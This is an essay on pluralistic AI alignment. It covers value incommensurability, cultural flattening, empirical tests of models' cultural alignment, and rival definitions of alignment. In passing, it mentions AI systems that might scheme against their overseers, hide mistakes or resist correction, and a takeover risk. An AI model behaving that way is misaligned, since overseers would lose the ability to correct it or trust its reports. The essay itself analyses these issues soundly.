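AI companies have begun to make some decisions country by country. eWeek's *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market* (2026) reported that OpenAI was working with the technology group G42 on a version of ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates, adapted to the local dialect, culture and law. Under OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), localisation may change ChatGPT's language or tone but not "the substance or balance of facts presented", and users will be told when the law requires an omission. Some rules apply everywhere, including a ban on helping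 with persecution or mass surveillance.

These limits seem sensible, but they are the same for every country, so a government that rejects them still conflicts with OpenAI. A national version can also misrepresent people within the country. Most residents of the Emirates, for example, are foreigners, and a version fitted to the national culture might suit many of them badly.

### Values with no common scale

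Even a single value system may not give a clear answer. In *The Pursuit of the Ideal*, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that some of the great goods "cannot live together", so people must choose between them, and every choice may bring an irreparable loss.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* entry calls two options *incommensurable* if neither is better than the other and they aren't equally good either. One reason to think such options exist is the small improvement argument, as the philosopher Ruth Chang calls it. Suppose the managers judge that a policy of candour is neither better nor worse than a policy of putting families first, and they then add free interpreters to the family policy. If the two policies had been equally good, this improvement would make the family policy better than candour. But the managers would probably still judge that neither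 is better, which suggests that the policies weren't equally good.

Some philosophers reply that "better" is vague, like "bald", so it is indeterminate which policy is better. Chang thinks that such options can be *on a par*, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. She compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, but Mozart is clearly more creative than a bad sculptor. A series of slightly better sculptors could lead from the bad one to Michelangelo, and no small step in it should make comparison with Mozart impossible. Mozart and Michelangelo must therefore be comparable, even though neither is better and they aren't equal.

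*The Specification Trap* argues that incommensurability is a serious problem for AI because there is no right weighting of values to discover. On this view, a system that picks a weighting arbitrarily can no longer claim to be aligned. But a choice can be justified without being the best one. Under the standard that the economist Amartya Sen calls *maximization*, a choice is justified if no alternative is better. Both of the managers' policies meet this standard, so they can adopt either. Neither this standard nor the shared-action test requires a common scale.

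Under maximization, though, the managers could give up the family policy with interpreters for candour, and later give up candour for the family policy without interpreters. Each step is permissible, but they end up with a worse version of the policy they started with. The philosopher John Broome answers that in choosing candour over the better family policy, they also rejected every worse version of it, so they should keep to candour unless they disown their first choice. An assistant that decided afresh in each conversation would need a record of its earlier choices to follow this advice.

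Chang has proposed that a machine facing a hard choice should stop and wait for a person. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) objects that she doesn't say what sort of AI she means, and holds that arbitrary picking is acceptable in some hard choices. Her proposal suits the daughter's case, because her family can commit itself to candour or mercy and an assistant can't make that commitment for it.

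*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) extends Chang's idea from one person's choice to a choice involving many stakeholders. But if some people in a group are certain that honesty matters more and the rest are certain that mercy does, there may be nobody who finds the choice hard, so more reflection may not help the group.

### Categories that a culture doesn't use

To find out what people accept, a system has to put their views into words and categories that may not be their own. Hsieh and Lian (2026) argue in *Language Unalignability* that some concepts have no faithful translation between certain languages. They represent a concept as a cloud of points, one for each sentence that uses it, positioned by a language model. A faithful translation should match the centres of the two clouds and preserve which uses are close to each other. They call a pair of concepts *unalignable*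 if no mapping does both within a chosen tolerance.

One of their examples is the Mandarin phrase *xīnkǔ le*, which speakers use in four registers and can convey social rank and indebtedness. A program that always translated it as "good job" would lose those differences. If the benchmark's one reference translation was also "good job", the program would still get full marks.

Hsieh and Lian claim only that translation fails for a class of concepts, such as honorifics. Their evidence is suggestive. In a small test covering 204 languages, translation quality varied with language family, but it varied just as much with the resources available for each language, and they accept that more data might solve the problem. A translator can also often explain in a few sentences what no single phrase conveys, though this helps more with descriptions and advice than with forms and training labels, which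 have no room for an explanation.

Rashid Mushkani calls a related problem *ontological flattening* in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*. It turns a local or contested meaning into a narrow technical category that people then treat as neutral. Mushkani gives four conditions for it:

- The original concept is contested, or depends on its context or history.
- The AI system fixes it as a restricted category, measure, target or rule for combining judgements.
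- Disagreement, uncertainty, abstention or context is lost, or counts as noise.
- The people affected have no real way to challenge or revise the result, before or after the system is used.

Every AI system needs categories, so the definition has to allow ordinary simplification. Mushkani considers abstraction legitimate if its scope is limited, its rationale is documented, known alternatives and dissent stay on record, and the people affected can seek revision or appeal.

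One of Mushkani's cases is *LIVS* (Mushkani, Nayak and colleagues, 2025), a two-year project with 30 community organisations in Montreal to train an image generator to depict inclusive public spaces. Workshop participants proposed 634 concepts, which the project merged into 35 and then six: accessibility, safety, comfort, invitingness, inclusivity and diversity. Participants judged pairs of images on up to three of these at a time, using a slider with a neutral midpoint. The researchers trained the model on 35,510 such annotations, but first reduced the judgements on each pair to a single winner by majority vote. In a later comparison with the original model, about 700 judgements favoured the new model, 300 favoured the original and 1,100 were neutral.

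The new model won 70% of the time if we leave out the neutral judgements, and about a third of the time if we include them. A neutral judgement could mean that the images were equally good, that they showed too little, or that a gain in comfort cancelled out a loss in safety.

The case meets some of the four conditions better than others. People dispute what makes a square safe, and the project turned safety into a category. The training labels left out neutral answers and the trade-offs between criteria, although the dataset kept neutral comparisons. Participants helped choose the six criteria, but it is unclear how much authority they had over later revisions and uses. Mushkani therefore says a risk of compression remains, and suggests keeping a separate preference for each criterion and reporting neutral answers as results in their own right.

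A hospital form with the single question "Patient informed: yes or no?" would be a clearer example if nobody could change it. Neither answer describes the Indian patients who know about their illness and accept that nobody discusses it with them. The form would be a legitimate abstraction if it had a third answer, space for notes and a way for patients to correct the record.

### Disagreement within a culture

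The shared-action test gives each value system one set of acceptable actions, but members of a culture rarely agree on one. Suppose 60% of a community accepts only telling the relatives and 40% accepts only telling the patient. If the community's set includes anything that some member accepts, it contains both policies, and the test is too easy to pass. If it includes only what every member accepts, it is empty. If it follows the majority, it leaves out the only policy that 40% of the community accepts.

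The same problem affects descriptions and advice. According to *Generative AI Alignment with Hinduism's Theological Plurality and Sacred Representation* (2026), Hindu religious knowledge is spread across texts, commentaries, oral traditions, regional practices, philosophical schools and devotional lineages, and AI systems reduce it to one confident answer. Adapting to each user doesn't solve this, because a system that goes along with a user's views can reinforce caste hierarchy or the exclusion of women. The paper recommends that a system say when a question is contested, name the tradition it is answering from, and sometimes suggest asking an elder or a scholar.

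Arguments for culturally diverse AI can also oversimplify cultures. In *The Babelian Tower Of AI Alignment*, Gardels contrasts the individualism of Silicon Valley with Chinese beliefs in social interdependence, but acknowledges the risk of "reductive essentialism". *'Too much alignment; not enough culture'* (2025) compares culture to a fractal, which is as intricate close up as from far away, so collecting more data never captures it completely. It recommends adapting systems to clearly defined contexts instead.

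Even in a narrow context, representing different groups requires enough participants from each. *Street Review* (2025) broke down opinions of Montreal's streets by group, but it had only five LGBTQIA2+ participants and two with impaired mobility. Two people are too few to establish what disabled residents of Montreal think, though they can identify problems such as a broken pavement.

The choice of speakers is also disputed. The *Cagliari Statement on Linguistic and Conceptual Justice in AI* (Çimendereli, Contesi and Mizumoto, 2026) calls for aligning models separately for each language, using data on how ordinary speakers use their words. An AI agent commenting on the statement objected that this would give authority to the majority of each language's speakers and erase differences between dialects. Contesi replied that speakers differ in expertise, so the majority needn't decide, and that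 a language deserves more respect than one user's idiosyncrasies. But many people share a dialect, so it isn't one user's idiosyncrasy, and someone would have to decide which speakers were experts.

Consulting eminent people may not show which values are universal. UNESCO surveyed thinkers about human rights in 1947 and 1948, and decades later some scholars cited the survey as proof that human rights were universal. In *Introduction for Letters to the Contrary*, Goodale found that UNESCO's 1949 book on the survey contained 30 responses, while the archives held 22 more, as well as refusals that criticised the whole idea. Goodale considers it implausible that the survey demonstrated universality.

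The best reply is to make the system faithful to stated positions rather than to whole cultures. Members of any community could hold any of the four positions, Candour, Comfort, Kinship and Protection. A patient can choose one or reject them all without anyone having to decide what his culture believes.

### Value systems that claim to be the only true one

Some people believe that every value system but their own is mistaken. *The Manifold of the Absolute* (2026) distinguishes three views of religious diversity. Exclusivists hold that only one tradition offers salvation. Inclusivists hold that other traditions may share in the truth through their relation to one privileged tradition. John Hick's pluralism holds that all the major religions are equally valid responses to the same transcendent reality. An assistant that presents every religion as a valid path adopts Hick's view over the other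 two.

Marking a view as one among several reasonable ones, as Vishwarupe and colleagues advise, can have a similar effect, and so can a friendly tone. In Israelsen and colleagues' study of conversions, Gemini 3.1 Pro described two belief systems as "highly compatible", which no exclusivist would say of a rival faith. Leaving religion out isn't neutral either. *JaleesBench* (2026) cites a study in which 27 models brought up religion on everyday ethical questions less often than people expected.

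Detached statements, which report what a view holds without endorsing it, solve most of this problem for descriptions and advice. An assistant can say that, according to a certain church, no other path leads to salvation. This describes the church's claim to exclusive truth accurately, and the assistant doesn't have to add that the church is right or that its path is one of several.

For decisions, the best reply comes from the Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain, who wrote the introduction to UNESCO's 1949 book. In an address to UNESCO, reproduced in the Jacques Maritain Center's *The Range of Reason*, he said he was fully convinced that only his own justification of human rights was solidly based on truth. He could still agree on those rights with people equally sure of an incompatible justification. He thought it "essentially important" which of them was right, but they could act together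 without settling that first. In the same way, an exclusivist can accept the hospital's policy without calling his own faith one option among many.

This is harder when people consider the reason for an act to be part of the act itself. A family might accept silence as an act of devotion but not as a patient's decision to waive his rights, even if the doctors act the same way in both cases. The hospital could help by leaving its justification off the form. It can't help a man whose faith requires every hospital to follow it, because any policy he could accept would be unacceptable to people who hold the other positions. Mushkani would allow institutions to exclude demands that deny other people equal standing, as long as they give their reasons, record the dissent where it is safe, and provide a way to appeal or revise the decision. The managers may be right to exclude this man's demand,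 but they shouldn't tell him that their policy is faithful to his values.

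## What tests of current models show

If a hospital says its assistant reflects its patients' values, researchers can partly check this by asking the model questions that people have already answered and comparing the answers.

### Putting survey questions to models

Most tests borrow their questions from an existing survey. Researchers record how likely the model is to give each answer, then measure how far these probabilities are from a country's results. They use total variation and also the *Wasserstein distance*, which measures both how many answers would have to move to match the country's and how far along the scale they would have to move. Suppose 70% of a country calls religion "very important" and 30% "rather important". One model says "very" 70% of the time and "not very" 30%, while another says "very" 70% and "not at all" 30%. Both have a total variation of 0.3 from the country,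 but their Wasserstein distances are 0.3 and 0.6 if each step on the scale counts as one.

Two early studies used surveys in this way. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared models with American opinion polls and found that alignment training had made models' answers less like the public's. Durmus and colleagues (2023) used questions from international surveys and found that models put nearly all their probability on a few answers, while people's answers were spread out. Newer models have long since replaced the ones these studies tested.

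The *Inglehart-Welzel map* positions countries by their people's answers to ten questions on subjects such as trust, God, abortion and national pride. Its axes are two weighted sums of the answers, chosen statistically to best capture the differences between countries. One runs from traditional to secular values and the other from a concern with survival to a concern with self-expression. Researchers place a model on the map by applying the same weights to its answers. In 2024, Tao and colleagues did this with five GPT models, which landed near English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

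Which sense of representation a test bears on depends on what the researchers compare.

| Test | What researchers compare | Sense of representation |
|---|---|---|
| Survey questions with no country named | The model's answers and a population's | Descriptive: does it resemble them? |
| Survey questions answered "as" someone from a country | The model's answers and that country's | Encoding: does it have an accurate picture of them? |
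| Ratings of how well a reply covers people's views | The reply and each reader's own view | Descriptive, within a single reply |
| Instructions to follow a stated value | The reply and the value | Encoding: can it apply the value? |
| Choices between human and AI answers | Which answer readers like better | Symbolic, but only weakly, since liking an answer isn't accepting a representative |

### Small changes to the question

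Someone with a settled opinion should give the same answer whatever order the options are listed in. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested this on five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used 180 survey questions with results from 15 countries, and either reversed the order of the options or asked for an option's number instead of its text. These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between the countries (0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1).

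A model might answer surveys erratically and still behave consistently, so Khan and colleagues also had the models assess job applicants. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters in contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist, and the models judged 600 pairs. Asking the models to give reasons before their ratings had a large effect (0.77) when the letters differed in long-term or short-term thinking, and almost none (0.015) when they differed in attitudes to hierarchy. Some preferences were therefore fairly stable, but identifying them required testing several formats.

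Whether a test offers a neutral option can also change its result. Mazeika and colleagues made GPT-4o choose between saving lives in different countries, and concluded that it valued those lives unequally. When Khan and colleagues let it answer "no preference", it did so in every comparison between 11 countries, but a ranking appeared once they removed that option. This doesn't prove that GPT-4o is impartial, because a forced choice may reveal preferences that a model doesn't express when it can answer neutrally. But anyone who reports a model's values should also report which answers it was allowed to give.

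### How precise is a position on the map?

In August 2026, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tested how far a model's place on the map depends on chance and wording. They put the map's ten questions to 12 models. For each model and question, they measured the standard deviation of the answers over ten runs with different random seeds (σ_seed), and again over 30 versions of the instructions, in a neutral, friendly or combative tone (σ_prompt). They compared these with the standard deviation of the models' average answers (σ_culture):

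noise-to-signal ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

In 49 of the 117 model-question pairs with enough answers to measure (42%), the noise in the model's answers was larger than the typical difference between models. The highest ratio of noise to typical difference was 5.56. A change of tone moved one model by 2.4 units on the map, which is comparable to the distance between some countries. When asked whether homosexuality is justifiable, Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the newer models, answered 25 of 29 rewordings differently from the standard wording.

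The 42% depends partly on the formula. If both kinds of noise are 1.2 and the models differ by 2, adding the two kinds of noise gives a ratio of 1.2, but the usual method for combining independent errors, the square root of the sum of their squares, gives 0.85. A ratio can also be high because the models agree with one another, since the formula divides by the differences between models, not between countries. So we often can't tell two models apart, but we may still be able to tell a model from most of the world. All ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place landed in the self-expressive half of the map. Their results therefore support the finding that models lean towards Western values, but not claims about exactly which country a model resembles.

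If the lean comes from learning from mostly Western text, models built for other populations should sit nearer to those populations. The three Qwen2.5 models, which their Chinese developer trained on a lot of Chinese text, did not. All three were in the self-expressive half. The largest was close to GPT-4o, and the other two were far more secular than any other model. Two other models had no position because they refused to answer some of the questions. AceGPT-7B, trained for Arabic speakers, refused the one about national pride, and Llama 3.1-8B refused those about homosexuality and abortion. These refusals are a serious problem for the map because the topics that models are trained to avoid are often the ones that best separate cultures.

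Rewording a survey question to avoid a refusal can make the answers noisier. Nguyen and Ahmad first asked about "the role of God" because AceGPT wouldn't answer the survey's original wording. The reworded question had the noisiest answers of all ten, but it was only the sixth noisiest when they restored the original wording.

The Qwen and AceGPT models were small, with at most 7 billion parameters, and Nguyen and Ahmad asked every question in English. The same models might answer differently in Chinese or Arabic. Nguyen and Ahmad point out that even perfectly consistent answers could mislead, because a reliable measurement need not measure the right thing. When a person says that God is very important, we can expect other things of her, such as that she prays, but we don't know what to expect of a model that gives the same answer.

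### From a few answers to a whole culture

Researchers sometimes conclude that a model is aligned with a culture because it matches that culture on a few issues. Khan and colleagues tested this inference with a survey that scores countries on six dimensions, such as individualism and attitudes to hierarchy. They had models answer as people from 65 countries and sorted the countries into groups using all six scores. When they repeated the sorting with fewer scores, the groups based on only one or two matched the original groups little better than chance.

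The same thing happened with the real countries' scores, so the inference is at fault, not just the models. Two nations that agree about individualism may disagree about saving for the future. An assistant could describe Korean families' respect for elders well and still be wrong about what they want a dying father to know.

Khan and colleagues also told the models to answer as people from a particular country. With a prompt from earlier research, the average distance between models and people was 6.14 times the average distance between people in different countries. Using a program to add well-chosen examples to the prompt reduced the ratio to 1.94. On this measure, a neighbouring country's answers would usually be a better guide to a nation's views than a model imitating that nation.

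Part of the gap may come from the comparison itself. Each country's result summarises many people, and these results tend to be close together. A model that picks one answer per question is more like a single respondent, and most single respondents are also far from their national average. The large improvement from a better prompt also suggests that the instructions caused some of the failure.

Models do better when the instruction states a value instead of naming a nation. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, gave GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 everyday dilemmas with two possible actions and told them, for example, to put personal choice first. Before any further training, all three models were highly steerable towards either side. This fits the suggestion that a system should be faithful to stated positions instead of whole cultures. The daughter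 would probably get a more accurate answer by explaining what her family believes than by saying where it comes from.

### Morals drawn from stories

People also express their values when they interpret stories. Someone who reads Aesop's fable of the ant and the grasshopper might conclude that hard work pays off, or that those who have plenty should share. In *Lessons Without Borders?*, presented at the EMNLP conference, Wu and Piper (2026) used such lessons to test models without a questionnaire. They took summaries of 14 novels from 14 countries, translated each into 14 languages, and asked three people per story and language to write a moral, which produced 588 morals. Seven models wrote morals for the same summaries after being told to answer as a native speaker from the country concerned.

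A program scored how similar in meaning two story morals were. Morals by GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash were more similar to a person's moral than two people's morals in the same language were to each other. This doesn't necessarily mean the models represent the range of people's values well, because an average would show the same pattern. A group's average height, for example, is typically closer to each member's height than the members' heights are to one another. Both models' morals also varied much less from language to language than people's did. For one story, 12 of GPT-4o's 14 morals contained the word "justice".

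Wu and Piper call this cultural flattening, though their data mostly show a loss of differences between individuals. The average similarity between people writing in different languages was 0.42, and sharing a language raised it by only 0.011, which could be due to chance. So most of the variety the models lacked also exists among people in one country. The study had one story per country and three writers per translation, so it could easily have missed real cultural differences.

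The models' morals also stated common values more explicitly. GPT-4o labelled the morals using a standard list of ten values, and found no listed value in 36% of the human morals, compared with 3% of the models'. Gemini found fewer morals without a listed value, but they were again more common among the human ones. The models favoured widely shared values, such as security and benevolence, and neglected power, achievement and pleasure. This neglect matters because, according to research that Wu and Piper cite, cultures differ most in how much they endorse the less popular values.

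Readers still preferred morals written by GPT-4o to those written by people, even people from their own country. If a hospital tested its assistant by asking patients which answers they liked, an assistant that gave everyone much the same advice could score very well.

### What alignment training does to the range of answers

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, measured how far models' answers were from those of human populations before and after alignment training, with 0 meaning that two sets of answers match. Training increased the distance between Google's Gemma model's answers and Japan's from 0.33 to 0.51, and the distance from the United States' answers from 0.36 to 0.52. The two countries' answers are only 0.26 apart. The distance also increased in nearly every other comparison, and they concluded that training can reduce distributional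 pluralism, in which a model gives each answer as often as a population does.

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, thought the diversity had moved into individual replies rather than disappeared. They asked versions of Llama 2 the same 434 disputed questions five times each. The untrained version usually answered yes or no, and its answers varied. The trained version's replies were about eleven times as long, resembled one another more, and mostly presented both sides. So a user would see less variety across conversations but more within each reply, which is closer to Overton pluralism.

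Lake and colleagues also found that most of what the trained version left out was unhelpful. This evidence is weaker because GPT-4 judged helpfulness, and it might well give low ratings to views that few people hold.

Later work on newer models strongly supports the finding about distributions. In *Spectrum Tuning* (2025), Sorensen, Newman and colleagues compared the original and instruction-trained versions of Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 on seven datasets, most of them records of people's answers. The trained version was further from the target distribution in 20 of 21 comparisons, and the exception was a task about drawing balls from an urn. Training also made models worse at adapting to examples such as one person's earlier survey answers. Accuracy fell significantly in 35 of 76 comparisons and rose in 7. On tests with one right answer, it rose in 8 of 24 and fell in 2, so training had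 not made the models worse at learning from examples in general.

The evidence for a gain in Overton pluralism is more mixed. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, asked 1,208 Americans how well replies from eight models represented their own views on 60 questions. The score is the share of opinion groups that felt represented, and the models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41. They may cover more views than untrained models would, but they still leave most groups out.

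A reply can sound balanced and still cover only one view. The poster for *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* gives an example about carbon emissions with opinion groups of 49, 3 and 8 people. One model argued for strict rules and satisfied only the group of 49. Another recommended "a balanced approach" and satisfied only the 3 people who wanted that. Each reply covered one of the three groups, but the first scores 0.82 and the second 0.05 when the groups are weighted by size. Lake and colleagues' category of "both sides" answers might have hidden this difference, because recommending a compromise is also taking a position.

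Wu and Bodhwani argue that tests of coverage also need to check quality, because the views in a reply should be ones that people actually support or can defend. They add that AI judges' assessments need to be checked against people's, particularly on perspectives less familiar to the judge. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) found that models covered fewer views once the user had revealed a belief.

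### Why training narrows a model

Part of the reason is mathematical. Standard training rewards high-scoring answers and penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour. Dierking and colleagues use β for how weak that penalty is. If one answer scores higher than another by Δ, optimal training multiplies the original odds in its favour by e^(βΔ). If 60% of raters prefer telling the father and 40% prefer silence, the scores differ by about 0.41 under the Bradley–Terry model. If the model originally gave each answer half the time and β is 10, the odds become about 58 to 1, and silence comes up less than 2% of the time.

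A narrow default would matter less if people could still get other answers by asking for them. Dierking and colleagues tested this by training models to favour one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism versus collectivism. The models soon favoured that side on nearly all new questions, including those about work and family, which the training had left out. As training continued, they also became worse at taking the other side when told to.

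The models might have failed to follow instructions because they were refusing, or because they had lost the ability to identify which answer the other side would give. To find out, Dierking and colleagues asked them to identify the answer that matched a described value. When a model failed to follow an instruction, it usually also failed to identify the answer. The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 only on identifying answers, for both sides. It went from following almost no instructions to following over 90% of them, while its default mostly stayed the same. The two tasks had similar wording, so the improvement may partly reflect practice at a similar task.

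This experiment shows that a model's default behavior is separate from its abilities. A hospital could give its assistant a cautious default and still require it to explain a family's reasons accurately, if somebody tested for both. The experiment doesn't show how much companies' products have lost, because companies train their models on many goals at once.

### Training models to match a population

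If training can narrow a model's answers, it might also widen them. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a small Llama model on American survey results to learn the percentage of people who gave each answer instead of a single correct one. The important test was on questions it hadn't seen, because a model that only repeats known results adds nothing to the survey. The average Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and the public's fell from 0.22 before training to 0.12 on the training questions and 0.13 on new ones, so nearly all of the improvement carried over to new questions.

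Some of this improvement came only from lower confidence. Jo also made the original model's answers uniformly less certain, without teaching it anything about what Americans think about each question. That alone reduced the distance to 0.17, over half of the improvement. A model that was overconfident about everything would match the public better if its answers became less certain.

In a second experiment, Jo trained the model on one of eight topics at a time, and in nearly every case its answers on the other topics also improved. Training on politics, for example, particularly helped with questions about trust in institutions. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Khan and colleagues' finding that a few issues are a poor guide to the rest. Training may have made the model less confident in general, which would help on every topic. Jo's topics also overlapped, since some questions about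 religion were also about politics. The study doesn't separate these explanations.

Open-ended questions were harder. Jo trained the same model on answers from the game show *Family Feud*, where contestants guess what 100 people said. On new questions, total variation fell only from about 0.74 to 0.67. The model also began to cut some stories short and tell jokes without punchlines. After training on the opinion surveys, it did worse on a test of general knowledge.

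Sorensen and colleagues tested whether the match carries over to different sources of data. Their method, Spectrum Tuning, trains models on varied answers from many people and tasks. In 21 comparisons on seven datasets from sources outside the training data, the tuned models were closer to the target than the original versions in 10, equally close in 10 and further away in one. They were generally less capable than ordinary instruction-trained models. Together, the two studies are good evidence that a match can extend to new multiple-choice questions. They provide less evidence on whether a match with Americans helps a model represent anyone else, or whether a match on a questionnaire affects the advice a model gives.

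A developer could instead set a target for how often each view should appear, and add a penalty for missing it. Dierking and colleagues calculated the best compromise. In the example where silence fell below 2%, suppose the target is 60% for telling the father and 40% for silence. If this penalty is as strong as the penalty for departing from the model's original behaviour, silence rises to only about 10%. If it is nine times as strong, silence rises to about 32%. In a first trial, a Llama model's views moved closer to a target while the model still learned to favour one side of a different issue.

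For practical reasons, that trial measured the mix of views across all relevant questions combined, so a model could meet its target while always giving one view to some families and another view to the rest.

### Kinds of representation that remain untested

None of these tests measures substantive representation, because none follows what happens to people after they take a model's advice. The experiment with delegates and trustees came closest, but its voters were imaginary. To find out whether the hospital's assistant served patients, researchers would have to ask patients whether they had learned as much as they wanted to, and compare hospitals that used the assistant with hospitals that didn't. They would also need to include patients whose relatives had kept the truth from them, but it would be hard to question those patients without revealing it.

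Symbolic representation is largely untested too. Poole-Dayan and colleagues asked people whether a reply represented their view, but someone can recognise her view in a reply and still object to a machine speaking for her family. A test of answers can't measure formalistic representation, which concerns who authorised the assistant and who answers for its mistakes. A patient would have to look for that in the hospital's rules and contracts.

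## Whether alignment by definition requires representing diverse values

Suppose researchers ran every test they could and found that the hospital's assistant represented its patients badly. Some people would call it misaligned for that reason. Others would say it was aligned but had a different fault, or would ask whom it was supposed to be aligned with. They could agree about everything the assistant does and still disagree about whether it is aligned, because they mean different things by the word.

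"Alignment" has no single established meaning that would settle whether it requires representing diverse values. In *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) describe three ideals that researchers pursue under this name: that systems reliably do the tasks people give them, that their use doesn't create or worsen harmful trends in society, and that powerful future systems don't take over. These ideals can conflict. For example, training a model to make fewer factual errors reduces misinformation, but it might also make a future system better at scheming against the people overseeing it. The phrase "AI alignment" first appeared around 2016 in research on preventing a takeover, which slightly favours a narrow meaning, though the meanings of words often broaden over time.

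### Trying to do what someone wants

In 2018 Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, defined an aligned AI as one that is trying to do what its operator wants. He also calls this *intent alignment*. On the podcast AXRP in 2021, he gave the example of a misaligned system that wants the world to contain a lot of paperclips, while humanity wants people to flourish.

The definition is about a system's motives, not its knowledge or skill. If an assistant buys apples because it thinks its employer likes them, it is aligned even if the employer prefers oranges. The hospital's assistant could likewise be aligned with the managers and still draft a policy they dislike because it misunderstood what they wanted.

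The best argument for this definition is that it separates two kinds of failure that need different remedies. The managers can correct an assistant that misunderstood them, and it will help them do so. An assistant working against them might hide its mistakes or resist correction, which would be far more dangerous in a very powerful system. The definition also leaves people free to decide who the operator should be, which could be a patient, a hospital board or a parliament. An intent-aligned system has to take account of diverse values only if its operator wants it to.

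Tan Zhi Xuan, who later led the work on *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argued in a 2020 talk that alignment researchers draw on too little of the world's philosophy. They tend to model people as maximising rewards and to judge actions by their outcomes. But on one reading of Confucian thought, rituals and forms of politeness have value in themselves because people need them to express respect. Zhi Xuan wanted researchers to take such traditions seriously, partly in case the familiar theories are wrong, but above all out of respect for people's freedom to choose their own ideals.

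Another alignment researcher replied that this worry fits only one way of building AI, in which engineers define the good and a superintelligent system maximises it, so a mistake in the definition could be disastrous. Engineers could instead build systems that carry out particular tasks as people intend, such as investing some money without taking too much risk. Avoiding catastrophe would then not require defining the good. Markets, regulation and public pressure would determine how people used these systems, which the researcher considered a matter of governance rather than alignment.

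Zhi Xuan answered that doing a task the way people intend requires common sense, including moral common sense, which may be about as hard to build into a machine as a definition of the good. The other researcher disagreed, arguing that children learn common sense without any theory of ethics, and that small errors do less damage if a system isn't pushing one goal as far as it can.

The reply is convincing about preventing catastrophe. Families who disagree bitterly about disclosure all want an assistant that won't seize control of the hospital, and engineers can work on that without settling their disagreement. The reply is less convincing about the tasks the assistant is given. One of the researcher's own examples was suggesting good policies on student debt, and people disagree about which policies are good. If the managers ask for a good disclosure policy but disagree about what would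 make it good, their request has no single meaning for the assistant to follow.

Christiano's wording raises the same problem. In the interview he moves from what "you" want to what "we" want and then to humanity. The shift doesn't matter in the paperclip example, because hardly anyone wants a world full of paperclips, but it matters a great deal for the managers' policy. He does accept that working out the meaning of "what the operator wants" is part of the alignment problem.

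Critics also worry that a narrow definition makes other problems sound less urgent, such as helping people understand their own values or protecting those values from manipulation. Christiano agreed that nobody should use a definition to decide which research matters most.

### Representation as part of the meaning

Sorensen and colleagues start from the aim that AI should be "designed to serve all", including people with different values. This suggests a broader definition of alignment, under which a system is misaligned to the extent that it fails to represent some of the people it affects, however well it follows instructions.

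The best argument for the broader definition is about what developers tell the public. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, observe that the industry presents alignment as "benefiting humanity" without acknowledging how much people differ. A company that had tested a drug only on men couldn't honestly call it safe for adults. A developer is in a similar position if it calls a system aligned with human values after asking only its own staff what they value.

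Vishwarupe and colleagues add that conflicts between values should be visible to the people deliberating. If the hospital's assistant gave every family advice that the family liked, the managers might wrongly conclude that their patients all agreed.

But "represent" has several meanings, and the definition doesn't specify which one a system has to satisfy. Some systems are also properly meant to serve very few people. If an order of nuns commissions an assistant that answers only from the order's rule of life, leaving out atheists doesn't make the assistant misaligned. Supporters of the definition can avoid classifying it as misaligned by counting only the people a system affects.

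More seriously, the definition puts a system that does exactly what a dictator tells it in the same category as one that deceives everyone, including the dictator. Under the definition, both are misaligned because neither represents the public. But engineers might repair the deceptive system, while making the obedient one represent the public would require a change of government.

### Obedience to fairly chosen principles

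Based on Gabriel and Keeling's argument, alignment could be defined as following principles chosen through a fair process. People would help choose the principles, but the system's answers wouldn't have to resemble anyone's opinions. Similarly, a court can apply one law to everyone, including people who voted against it. This definition also explains what is wrong with a system that serves only the powerful, since the people it harms had no part in choosing its instructions. It addresses Kasirzadeh's worry about legitimacy too, because a developer could choose excellent values without having the right to choose them for everyone else.

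Most AI systems, however, have no fairly chosen principles to obey. If nobody has written a charter for the hospital's assistant, we couldn't call it aligned by this definition, even if every patient, relative and doctor liked what it did. A supporter of the definition could say the system need only obey the principles that a fair process would have produced, but nobody has agreed to those principles.

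### Aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost

In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix argues that a sufficiently complex system can be aligned only to some degree, and that it can be well aligned with one principal and badly aligned with another. On this view, the useful question is whether the system is "aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost".

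LaCroix's definition comes from economists' work on delegation. When an employer hires someone, things can go wrong because the two have different goals, or because one knows something the other doesn't. According to LaCroix, an alignment problem can arise whenever a person delegates a task to an AI system and either the system's objective function differs from the person's true objective or one side has information the other lacks. This gives three *axes* along which a system can be misaligned:

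- *Objectives*: whether the quantity the system maximises captures what people really want. If the hospital trains its assistant to reduce complaints, the assistant may learn to recommend silence.
- *Information*: whether people can understand and check what the system does. The managers may not be able to tell whether it recommends silence for patients' sake or because upset relatives give it bad ratings.
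- *Principals*: whose goals count when people want different things.

LaCroix divides principals into "shareholders", who build, deploy, regulate, use or profit from a system, and "stakeholders", whom it affects. The groups can overlap. The daughter is a shareholder in this sense because she uses the hospital's assistant, while her father is only a stakeholder.

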